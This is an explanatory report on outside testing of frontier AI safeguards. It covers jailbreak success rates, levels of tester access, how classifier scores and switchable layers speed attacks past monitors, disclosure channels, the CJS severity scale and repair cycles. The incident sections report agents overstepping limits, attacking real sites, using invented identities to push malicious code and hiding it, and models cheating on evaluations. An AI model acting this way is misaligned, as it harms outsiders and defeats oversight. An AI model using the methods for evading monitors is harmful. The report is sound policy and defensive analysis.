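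Publishing comparisons seems to influence developers, at least for a while. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes an earlier FAR.AI test of whether models would try to persuade people of extremist ideas. After FAR.AI shared the results with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, newer versions of their models tried this much less often, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points. By February 2026, however, FAR.AI found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request for such persuasion.

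FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard as major models come out. Newer models already appear in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the figure for chemical weapons was 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50 per cent chance of success after about 12 tries against the Google model and 49 against the OpenAI one. Gray Swan's and FAR.AI's measures differ too much to tell whether Google has improved since July, but Google was still behind OpenAI.

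## How much access testers get

FAR.AI attacked the four companies' models through the interfaces available to any paying customer. At OpenAI in 2025, by contrast, UK AISI's testers could read the monitors' reasoning and never lost an account. The most detailed public descriptions of such access are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and one Anthropic published the same day. A tester may have several of the kinds of access below at once. The last column lists only cases with public terms, and "the institutes" means UK AISI and CAISI.

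| Access | What it lets a tester do | Does a real attacker have it? | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public product | Attack what customers use | Yes | FAR.AI's leaderboard; Amazon on Fable 5; CAISI on the released ChatGPT Agent |
| The product with bans lifted | Fail as often as necessary | No, but an attacker can open or buy new accounts | UK AISI at OpenAI, 2025 |
| Unreleased safeguards | Find weaknesses before customers depend on the product | No | The institutes at Anthropic; UK AISI at OpenAI; Anthropic's bounty hunters; OpenAI's 16 biologists |
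| Helpful-only models | See what a full answer looks like | Not for the same model, though some downloadable models are easy to strip of refusals | The institutes at Anthropic; UK AISI at OpenAI; SecureBio on ChatGPT Agent |
| Classifier scores or the monitor's written reasoning | See how close a failed attempt came, or why it failed | No | The institutes at Anthropic (scores); UK AISI at OpenAI (reasoning); private red-teamers on GPT-5.6 (both) |
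| Design documents and content policy | Choose where to attack and know what counts as a success | Only what developers publish | The institutes at Anthropic; UK AISI at OpenAI |
| Power to switch off single layers | Work on one defence at a time | No | UK AISI at OpenAI; Anthropic gave the institutes ready-made versions with different amounts of protection |
| The developer's staff time | Get quick answers, repairs and special versions | No | Daily contact with Anthropic in critical phases; roughly weekly meetings with OpenAI |

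### Why deeper access speeds up the search

An outsider learns little from a failed attempt, because the service usually doesn't reveal which layer stopped it. Suppose an attacker needs one trick to get past the model's refusals and another to get past the monitor, and only one of 100 candidates works for each. Someone who sees only success or failure may have to try all 10,000 pairs. A tester who can switch off the monitor finds the trick for the refusals in at most 100 attempts, then switches the monitor back on and finds the second trick in at most 100 more.

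Real tricks interfere with one another. A disguise that works on the model may be more likely to trigger the monitor, so the saving would often be smaller. OpenAI let UK AISI work in this way by disabling individual layers. Anthropic supplied versions ranging from a model with no protection to one with every safeguard, so the institutes could develop an attack on the unprotected model and adapt it to each better-protected version.

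Classifier scores help testers see which blocked attempts came closest to getting through. If the service blocks three rewordings of a request, an outsider knows only that none of them worked, while a tester who sees that they scored 0.99, 0.97 and 0.71 knows to develop the third. A monitor's written reasoning can be even more useful, because it may include the phrase that gave the request away. It can also mislead, since it does not always match what determined the monitor's verdict.

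With a helpful-only model, testers can compare a jailbroken answer with the model's unrestrained answer. If both are poor, the model probably lacks the knowledge, but if only the jailbroken answer is poor, the jailbreak has made it worse. Anthropic reports that its helpful-only versions let the institutes score harmful answers more precisely.

Anthropic also gave the institutes details of how the safeguards were built, a list of known weaknesses, the specific requests its policy prohibited, and the criteria for judging answers. Anthropic says this spared them from "searching blindly". These documents could also narrow the search too much, because testers who start with the developer's list of weaknesses may spend their time where the developer has already looked.

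The developer's staff can save testers from wasting days on faults unrelated to security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for more rigorous outside assessment of AI companies, lists several such faults: very low limits on requests, bugs that appear only after hours of testing, and providers that swap in a weaker model without notice when their servers are overloaded. An engineer who can see the servers could quickly identify any of these. But regular contact doesn't guarantee a working test, as the faulty copy of GPT-5.5 showed.

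### What a ban costs an attacker

Lifting bans for testers can greatly reduce the number of accounts they need. In a hypothetical case, finding a jailbreak takes 500 attempts that the monitors flag, and the developer bans an account after 5 flags. An attacker would need 500 ÷ 5 = 100 accounts, while a tester exempt from bans would need one.

How much money and work 100 accounts take depends mostly on whether the developer can tell that they belong to the same person. If it can't, the attacker spends some money and does a lot of tedious work. If it recognises the attacker's payment card or device after the first ban, and then bans each new account at its first flag, the attacker needs 496 accounts. An attacker who can do four-fifths of the work on a downloadable model needs only 20 accounts instead of 100 if the developer can't link them.

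An estimate of an attacker's effort based on a tester's results also has to allow for the tester's other privileges. Suppose the tester can see classifier scores and so needs only 50 flagged attempts. Dividing 50 by 5 gives 10 accounts, but an attacker without the scores would still need 100. For the same reason, an outsider would probably have set off more flags than UK AISI did at OpenAI in 2025.

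### Does deep access exaggerate the danger?

OpenAI argues that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for real attackers to reach. UK AISI found more serious problems in ChatGPT Agent than the 16 biologists did, and VentureBeat attributed much of its success to its access to the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's policies. But the institute's team also included specialists in jailbreaking, so access was not the only difference between the two groups.

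The case for deep access is that testers have less time than attackers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for the leading developers, gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards was unusually long, lasting from May to August 2025.

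Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Deeper access can partly make up for the short time. If a model complies with a request once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who sees only its replies needs about 1,000 attempts to see it comply. A tester who can read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word can often estimate the chance of compliance from far fewer. However, more access can also take more time to use, and testers with three days may never open most of the documents they are given.

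Four testers working full-time for 20 business days put in 640 hours. Four criminals who work the same hours for 47 weeks of the year put in 7,520, about 12 times as many. To compensate, deep access would have to make each of the testers' hours about 12 times as productive, or 47 times if the test lasted only a week. The pairs of tricks in the earlier example gave up to a 50-fold saving, so gains of that size are possible, but nobody involved in these cases has published a measurement of the actual gain.

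These cases are weak evidence of how much access matters. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, while FAR.AI, which had only a customer's access, found none. But UK AISI could also adapt its attacks, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of access. A better experiment would have two equally skilled teams attack the same safeguards and show the scores to only one team.

How much access matters depends on what the test is for. The AI Security Institute says its work with developers is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems. Deep access is clearly better for strengthening systems, because the developer can repair a weakness that testers found with the developer's help, whether or not a criminal would have found it that year.

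Governments need to know how hard an attack would be for someone without help, which a test with deep access can't measure directly. A second team with ordinary accounts could attack the same product, and the developer could publish both results.

### Black, grey and white boxes

Researchers who study outside evaluation mostly favour more access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that tests based only on a system's outputs are not enough for rigorous assessment, and cites evidence that they miss risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows closer scrutiny. It acknowledges that scrutiny, security and efficiency conflict to some extent, but finds that developers have not adopted all the secure arrangements already available.

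Charnock and colleagues divide access into access to the model, information about it, and time. They describe three types of model access. With black-box access, testers send requests and read replies, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Testers may also get a helpful-only version and be able to turn classifiers on and off. Grey-box access adds some view of the internals, such as word probabilities or the classifiers' responses to each request, and may let testers train the model further. With white-box access, testers can examine everything, including gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. An attacker can use a classifier's gradients to find which words to alter instead of guessing.

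The institutes' access to Anthropic's classifier scores counts as grey-box under this scheme. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outsiders testing a closed model with white-box access. They consider it "clearly within reach" for the leading companies to give testers grey-box access and substantial information about the model.

Their proposals concern tests of what a model can do. The case for white-box access is weaker in tests of how well safeguards protect a closed product, because customers cannot see the product's gradients and an attack that depends on them may be impossible in practice. Gradients matter more for models that anyone can download, because every attacker can compute them.

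Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. Anyone who obtained the testers' notes on a classifier's weak points could use them to get past it. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a firm that works for several developers could reveal one developer's methods to another. Developers also have to assign staff to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything a tester opens, and confidentiality agreements.

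Another solution is to give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes. They would usually work in the developer's offices, so sensitive material need not leave the premises. METR tried this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved.

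The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators, and Anthropic has promised to do so on an ongoing basis. The September proposal focuses on how developers use AI internally, not on the safeguards around public products. But an embedded evaluator would also be well placed to examine account reviews and bans. These depend on staff and private user data, and OpenAI switched them off for UK AISI's tests.

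A developer can also withdraw access, and governments can influence that decision. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies to keep their new models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 (released on 22 September), from the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, officials had not always applied it strictly, because UK AISI had tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before their general release.

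### Agents that attacked real people

Deep access can also endanger people who have nothing to do with the test. On the morning of 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AI agents on the system were supposed to be attacking a simulated computer network. To measure the most the agents could do, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

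The institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Such actions therefore occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, and in 1 of Sol's 35. These rates are only a rough guide because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind.

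In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert person, not a technical barrier.

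The institute had given the agents the internet connection, so they did not break out of their test environment. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but the agents had been taking these actions since 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because the institute had no system for watching what agents did during a test. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. Errors in some instructions led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the task within its limits, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

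AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and admits that it did not reconsider soon enough. It had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it published a post reporting that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but in both cases an agent ignores the intended limits of a task in order to complete it.

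This was a capability test, so switching off the classifiers was normal procedure. Testers who attack safeguards can face the same danger. A chatbot that is only asked single questions has no way to affect anyone else, but UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 worked on long hacking tasks, in which the model uses tools. After such a jailbreak, the tester has an agent much like the ones in the July exercise and needs equally strong containment.

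AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work. With support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designs them. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, which had been the default for these exercises. The monitoring is meant to flag or block actions outside the task as they happen, and AISI also checks that agents can solve a task in the intended way. It described these changes as one phase of continuing work.

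### The company name that turned out to be real

Irregular had a similar problem that month. It had built a simulation in which a model helps a dishonest employee steal data from an invented company, but its checks missed that the company's name matched a real internet domain. The models had internet access, and in a handful of runs they attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. They exploited weaknesses, extracted credentials and got into a production database.

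Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) blamed a misconfiguration in the test environment and said the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Irregular also calls the access unintentional. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, a person familiar with the matter gives a slightly different explanation, saying that the internet connection was there to make the tests realistic but that the companies had different expectations because they had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Both explanations may be partly true. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with customers, which suggests that communication was at least part of the problem.

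Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. That rate is far below UK AISI's 10 in 122, but Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a typical release, so it should still expect an incident eventually. These incidents are hard to find in the logs because the models are supposed to attack computers, so ordinary monitoring software flags nearly everything they do. Irregular disabled the simulation, notified those affected and began reviewing more of its models' behaviour by hand.

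OpenAI promised to review how it handles testers' requests for internet access and reduced safeguards, including how it expects testers to isolate and monitor a model and when they must stop a test. Stricter conditions would be reasonable, but they could slow outside testing. Irregular warns that some simulations are less realistic without controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. UK AISI already needs harder tests. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by early December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network UK AISI had built.

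## Reporting, grading, repairing and retesting

Irregular could call OpenAI when its test went wrong, and the government institutes had engineers to talk to. Most people who find a way past a safeguard have no such contact. In the ideal case, the finder reports the bypass privately, and the developer reproduces it, grades its severity and repairs the safeguard. The finder then attacks the repaired version, and the developer adds the attack to a permanent set of tests for later models. Software companies have handled security flaws roughly this way for decades. None of the cases from 2025 and 2026 has a public record of every step.

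### Where a finder can send a report

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting security problems, and only 18 per cent mentioned risks specific to AI.

Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google argues that such problems need long-term work by several disciplines, and it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and cannot explain the method that produced the answer.

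SpaceXAI asks people to email their reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed it about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI may have acted without telling him, but someone who reports a jailbreak and hears nothing can't know whether to try again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering, because a record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this happened at SpaceXAI.

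Anthropic has separate channels for reporting jailbreaks on different subjects. People who find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons can apply to its invited bounty, which requires a non-disclosure agreement. For hacking, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme in July 2026, when Fable 5 returned. Anyone can submit a suspected jailbreak of Fable 5 there without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but finders may report the same jailbreak to other companies and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

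Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about hacking than about biological weapons because the government had put pressure on it, not because the risks differ. Anthropic announced the programme on the day the export controls ended, which supports their view. There is still a reason to be stricter about biological weapons while a jailbreak works, because the harm could be much harder to reverse, but that reason becomes much weaker once the developer has fixed it.

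### Legal protection for finders

Jailbreaking a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and a safe harbour may not cover it. Anthropic's general bug bounty policy of May 2026 includes a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who research and report flaws in good faith. They must not exploit a flaw further than needed to prove it exists, deceive Anthropic's staff, make threats or demand payment. Anthropic decides whether someone has met these conditions. It also promises to acknowledge reports within three business days.

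However, the general policy covers flaws in Anthropic's code and infrastructure. It excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report them by email instead. Someone who does so can reasonably hope for the same treatment, but Anthropic does not clearly promise it. The Fable 5 programme should remove much of this doubt for hacking jailbreaks, since Anthropic openly invites reports of them.

Even a clear safe harbour has limits. Anthropic's promise covers only legal action, so the company could still close the finder's account. A company also can't make promises on behalf of prosecutors, or of a competitor whose model the finder tested with the same prompt.

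### Reproducing the attack

Conventional software usually does the same thing each time it receives the same input, so an engineer can reproduce a bug from a good report. A language model may refuse a request nine times and answer it on the tenth. Suppose a jailbreak works on 5 per cent of attempts and the developer tries it 20 times. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, and in that case the developer might wrongly reject the report. With 60 attempts, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

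Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws. The finder would state which system they tested and when, how to reproduce the flaw, and which of the developer's policies it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, the finder would also give figures on how often the bad answer appears. The date matters because developers change their safeguards without announcing it, so an attack that worked one day may fail the next.

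### What Britain's agencies took from software security

On 2 September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the UK on computer security, published *From bugs to bypasses*, which examines how far the methods of software security could help with jailbreaks. They started from the NCSC's advice to organisations on receiving reports of software flaws, as Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*. They also drew on UK AISI's experience of judging Gray Swan's 2025 contest and testing developers' safeguards.

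The agencies proposed bounty programmes, and disclosure programmes that simply receive reports. Much of their advice would suit any software company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles. A developer should define clearly what counts as a success, address known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each one an identifier. The agencies warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme would not by itself make a model safer. A developer with poor basic security should fix that first, or it may mishandle the reports it receives.

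Other parts of the system for handling software flaws did not carry over to safeguards, and the agencies listed these as open questions. Software companies usually know how to remove a flaw once they understand it, but the agencies asked how developers should repair safeguards at all. They also asked how to judge a bypass's severity without knowing where a customer was using the model, how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models, what rewards to offer, and how public a programme should be.

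*Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on reporting AI security problems, says that adapting existing processes is "doomed to fail". Its objections include unresolved questions about intellectual property and about who owns a vulnerability when, for example, one company trains a model, a second adapts it, and a third sells the product in which somebody finds a jailbreak. The later cases suggest that the British agencies' more moderate view was right. Private reporting and quick contact worked well for ChatGPT Agent, but developers still had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak when Amazon reported one in Fable 5.

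### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July 2026, after the dispute with the US government over how serious Amazon's finding was. It developed the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. The scale covers only hacking. Its five bands are CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical).

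Anthropic intends each band to be several times as serious as the one below it. If "several" meant five, a Critical jailbreak would be 5³ = 125 times as serious as a Low one.

The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes. One is capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, such as vulnerability scanners and other AI models. The top capability score, 4, is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up an expert, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it. Another axis is breadth, the number of targets or kinds of attack the jailbreak works on. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth.

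Ease of weaponization is how little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets 0. A jailbreak can therefore rise on the scale overnight if somebody posts it online.

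The grader adds the four scores, and the total determines the band. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4, and the kind of database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Two rules can override the total. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the grader may raise the band but never lower it. The grader may raise it, for example, if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another known weakness, or if it produces a single exceptionally dangerous result.

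Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on a very large number of computers. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. The same jailbreak today would be graded CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain would be zero.

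The 2021 version also shows why graders need to be able to raise a band. If the jailbreak found only Log4Shell, it would score 0 for breadth, which would lower its total, even though such a flaw could do enormous damage. Anthropic lists a hard-to-find, critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the grade.

### Grading Amazon's finding

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would be graded CJS-0 because weaker models could reproduce the results. The capability gain would then be zero, and the other three axes would not count. A critic who gave it even one point for capability gain would also have to score those axes, so the grade could rise by more than that point alone would raise it.

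| Axis | Case for a low score | Case for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models produced the same results | Amazon's flaws were easy ones, and the technique might have unlocked more of Fable 5's skill on harder targets |
| Breadth | The technique gave access to one kind of borderline task | It worked on several flaws, in both old and new code |
| Ease of weaponization | Researchers needed several manual steps to produce test scripts | The prompts looked like ordinary repair requests and needed little skill |
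| Discoverability | A trusted partner reported it privately | Amazon found it within two days of the launch, so others might soon have done the same |

The most important disagreement is about capability gain. Anthropic measured what Amazon's researchers obtained, while a critic would ask what a skilled attacker could obtain with the same technique on harder targets. Anthropic's description of this axis refers to the capabilities a jailbreak "unblocks", which seems closer to the critic's reading.

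The severity grade also depends on which tools are used for comparison. Another company's model might be able to find the same flaw, but only after somebody jailbreaks it. If such models count as available tools, weak safeguards at one company lower the severity grades of jailbreaks at all the others. This makes some sense when a developer is deciding which of its own weaknesses to fix first, because closing one route does little if attackers have another. But it is a poor measure of the total danger to the public, since every company could point to the others and give its own jailbreaks a low grade.

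The rule against lowering a grade does not help with either problem. A company that wants a low grade can argue for zero on the first axis instead of adjusting the total. The Fable 5 dispute between Anthropic and the administration was mostly about that judgement. With an agreed scale, they would have known what to argue about, but someone other than Anthropic would still have had to run the tests.

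Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, doesn't think it described a bypass at all. The scale doesn't address this objection separately. In its July list of what Fable 5 should block, Anthropic treats finding flaws that other models can find as mostly low-risk and writing exploits as high-risk. The single piece of demonstration code was therefore something Anthropic wanted to block, even though it would earn no points for capability gain.

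### Reactions and rival scales

Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed the scale and asked other developers to adopt a shared scale for all catastrophic risks. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals when a finder disputes a developer's grade, since a company has a reason to understate how badly its product failed.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a newsletter for security professionals, compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Companies used CVSS for years to decide what to repair first, although it doesn't show whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is important. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it. According to the article, the jailbreak scale will probably have the same weakness.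 A jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do far less damage than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers, but both could get the same CJS grade.

This criticism matters most to businesses that use the models. Anthropic has to repair one safeguard for everybody, so it can reasonably base a grade on the worst plausible use. The newsletter also favours having an independent body run the scale, preferably OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author is a founding member of that scoring project, but this doesn't weaken the objection to companies grading themselves.

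*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed rating jailbreaks on four axes shortly before Anthropic announced its own. The axes are universality, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how many people can get or reproduce the jailbreak, and depth, which is whether it works for one question, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, although UK AISI's results suggest that it matters a great deal. The institute jailbroke Fable 5 for single questions within hours, but took days to extend the jailbreak to agents' tasks.

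0DIN, a bounty programme for AI weaknesses, scores jailbreaks with a formula set out in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The number of vendors and models affected counts for 40 per cent of the score, and the jailbreak's flexibility across subjects and the danger of its output make up the rest. Anthropic's four axes give no points for working on other companies' models.

### Why repairing a jailbreak differs from fixing a bug

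Suppose the maker of the homework helper learns that pupils can get answers by asking for a scene in which a teacher reads them aloud. An engineer can fix an ordinary software bug by correcting the faulty line and checking that the rest of the program still works. The helper's refusal to give answers comes from millions of learned numbers, with no faulty line to correct, so the maker collects examples of the trick and retrains the classifier to recognise them.

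The next pupil asks for a radio play instead. Whether the retrained classifier recognises it depends on how well it has learned the general idea from the examples. If the maker responds by blocking all requests for drama, pupils who need help with a play for their English class will be refused too. Anthropic's improved classifier for Fable 5 had the same kind of drawback, since it flagged more harmless coding requests.

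Because attacks are rare, a stricter classifier can block many harmless requests for each additional attack it stops. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A stricter classifier catches 20 more attacks but also blocks an extra 0.1 per cent of the harmless requests. That is about 1,000 more harmless requests blocked a day, or 50 for each additional attack stopped.

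In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. People can phrase the same request in infinitely many ways, so some phrasing will always get through. The proof does not establish how long an attacker would need to find it, and developers can still make the search so slow and expensive that most attackers give up.

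Some repairs work better than Google's position implies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Anthropic's retraining experiment supports this, although its attacks all came from one period of red-teaming, so the newer attacks probably resembled the older ones. Some jailbreaks, like the encoded exchanges that got past Anthropic's classifiers, may still require a new design.

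When developers run closed models on their own servers, a repair can protect every user as soon as they install it, whereas a software patch protects only the people who apply it. Developers can't repair models that anyone can download in this way, because users can keep the old version.

### One jailbreak, several companies

A technique that works on one company's model may work on another's, so fixing one model may leave others vulnerable. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure policy, made this point after UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5, calling universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to report separately to each affected company. That is a lot to ask of a volunteer, particularly when some of the companies have no channel for receiving reports. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including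 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to share information of this kind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the members use this agreement.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and government, and give them a limited time to make repairs before the finder could publish. They model the clearinghouse on CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated repairs to software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can ignore it.

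CNAS would give a similar job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test variations of it on other companies' models and assess the danger before deciding on a response. This would have answered the main question about Amazon's finding. But after the Fable 5 order, some finders and developers might hesitate to report to a government that had just taken a model off the market. Either body's collection of working jailbreaks would also be very valuable to a thief.

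### How long repairs took, and who checked them

| Weakness | Time to repair | Kind of repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent hijacking, found by CAISI in July 2025 | One business day | Not described | None reported |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, attacked by UK AISI from May to August 2025 | Not published for individual flaws | Changes to the product and policy enforcement, and further classifier training | Yes, in repeated rounds, but none reported for the last GPT-5 jailbreak |
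| False notes of human review, Anthropic, 2025 | Not published | A patch, not described | None reported |
| Encoded exchanges, Anthropic, 2025 | Not published | New safeguard structure | None reported |
| GPT-5.5 hacking jailbreak, found by UK AISI in April 2026 | Not published | Several updates, not described | Failed because of a faulty copy |
| Amazon's finding on Fable 5, June 2026 | Less than three weeks | New classifier | CAISI tested the new safeguards, but no retest by Amazon reported |
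| GPT-5.6 hacking jailbreaks, found by UK AISI before July 2026 | Not published | Measures against the specific jailbreaks | Yes, and the institute found new ones in every round |

Only two of the seven repair times are public. They are hard to compare because OpenAI needed to break one link in a chain of software flaws, while Anthropic had to train a classifier and reach agreement on the result with a government that was keeping its model off the market. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that changes to its classifiers would often take one to ten days. It now promises to begin temporary measures against the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it confirms the severity, but when it made that promise it gave no deadlines for less severe classes.

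The two rows with clear retests come from UK AISI's work with OpenAI, in which the testers who found the flaws kept their access while OpenAI made changes. A developer that checks its own repair will usually try the attack it received, while the original tester knows which variations nearly worked and has less reason to stop early.

The number of attempts matters as much as who makes them. A tester needs about 300 failed attempts in a row to be 95 per cent confident that an attack succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. If exactly 1 per cent of attempts got through and each were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 69 tries. However, Anthropic says the answers that get through are too vague to help.

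After a successful retest, a developer can keep the attack to use on later versions. Software engineers call this regression testing, and it matters for AI because a new model may understand a cipher or follow a complicated game that its predecessor couldn't. OpenAI retried older jailbreaks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. When it measured its monitors on UK AISI's jailbreaks in 2025, it had already used the same jailbreaks to improve the monitors. Setting some attacks aside and never training on them gives a better measure, but the developer then can't use them to improve its safeguards.

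## What is published and what is withheld

Many gaps in the repair record exist because the people who know the answers have not published them. In the main cases involving the institutes and Amazon, the developer gave the fullest public account, and the testers often published little.

| Case | Published by the developer | Published by the testers | Published by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Five kinds of weakness, without numbers | Short notices referring readers to Anthropic | Attempts, hours and retest results |
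| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Counts of jailbreaks and reports, and the repair time for the hijacking attack | Short notices referring readers to OpenAI | Results of each round, and whether OpenAI fixed the last GPT-5 jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | The jailbreak, the six hours and the missing check | The same findings, a week later | The number of queries, and any later retest |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | UK AISI's findings in its own words, and a summary of Amazon's report | Nothing from Amazon | Amazon's report, and the results of US government testing before the launch |
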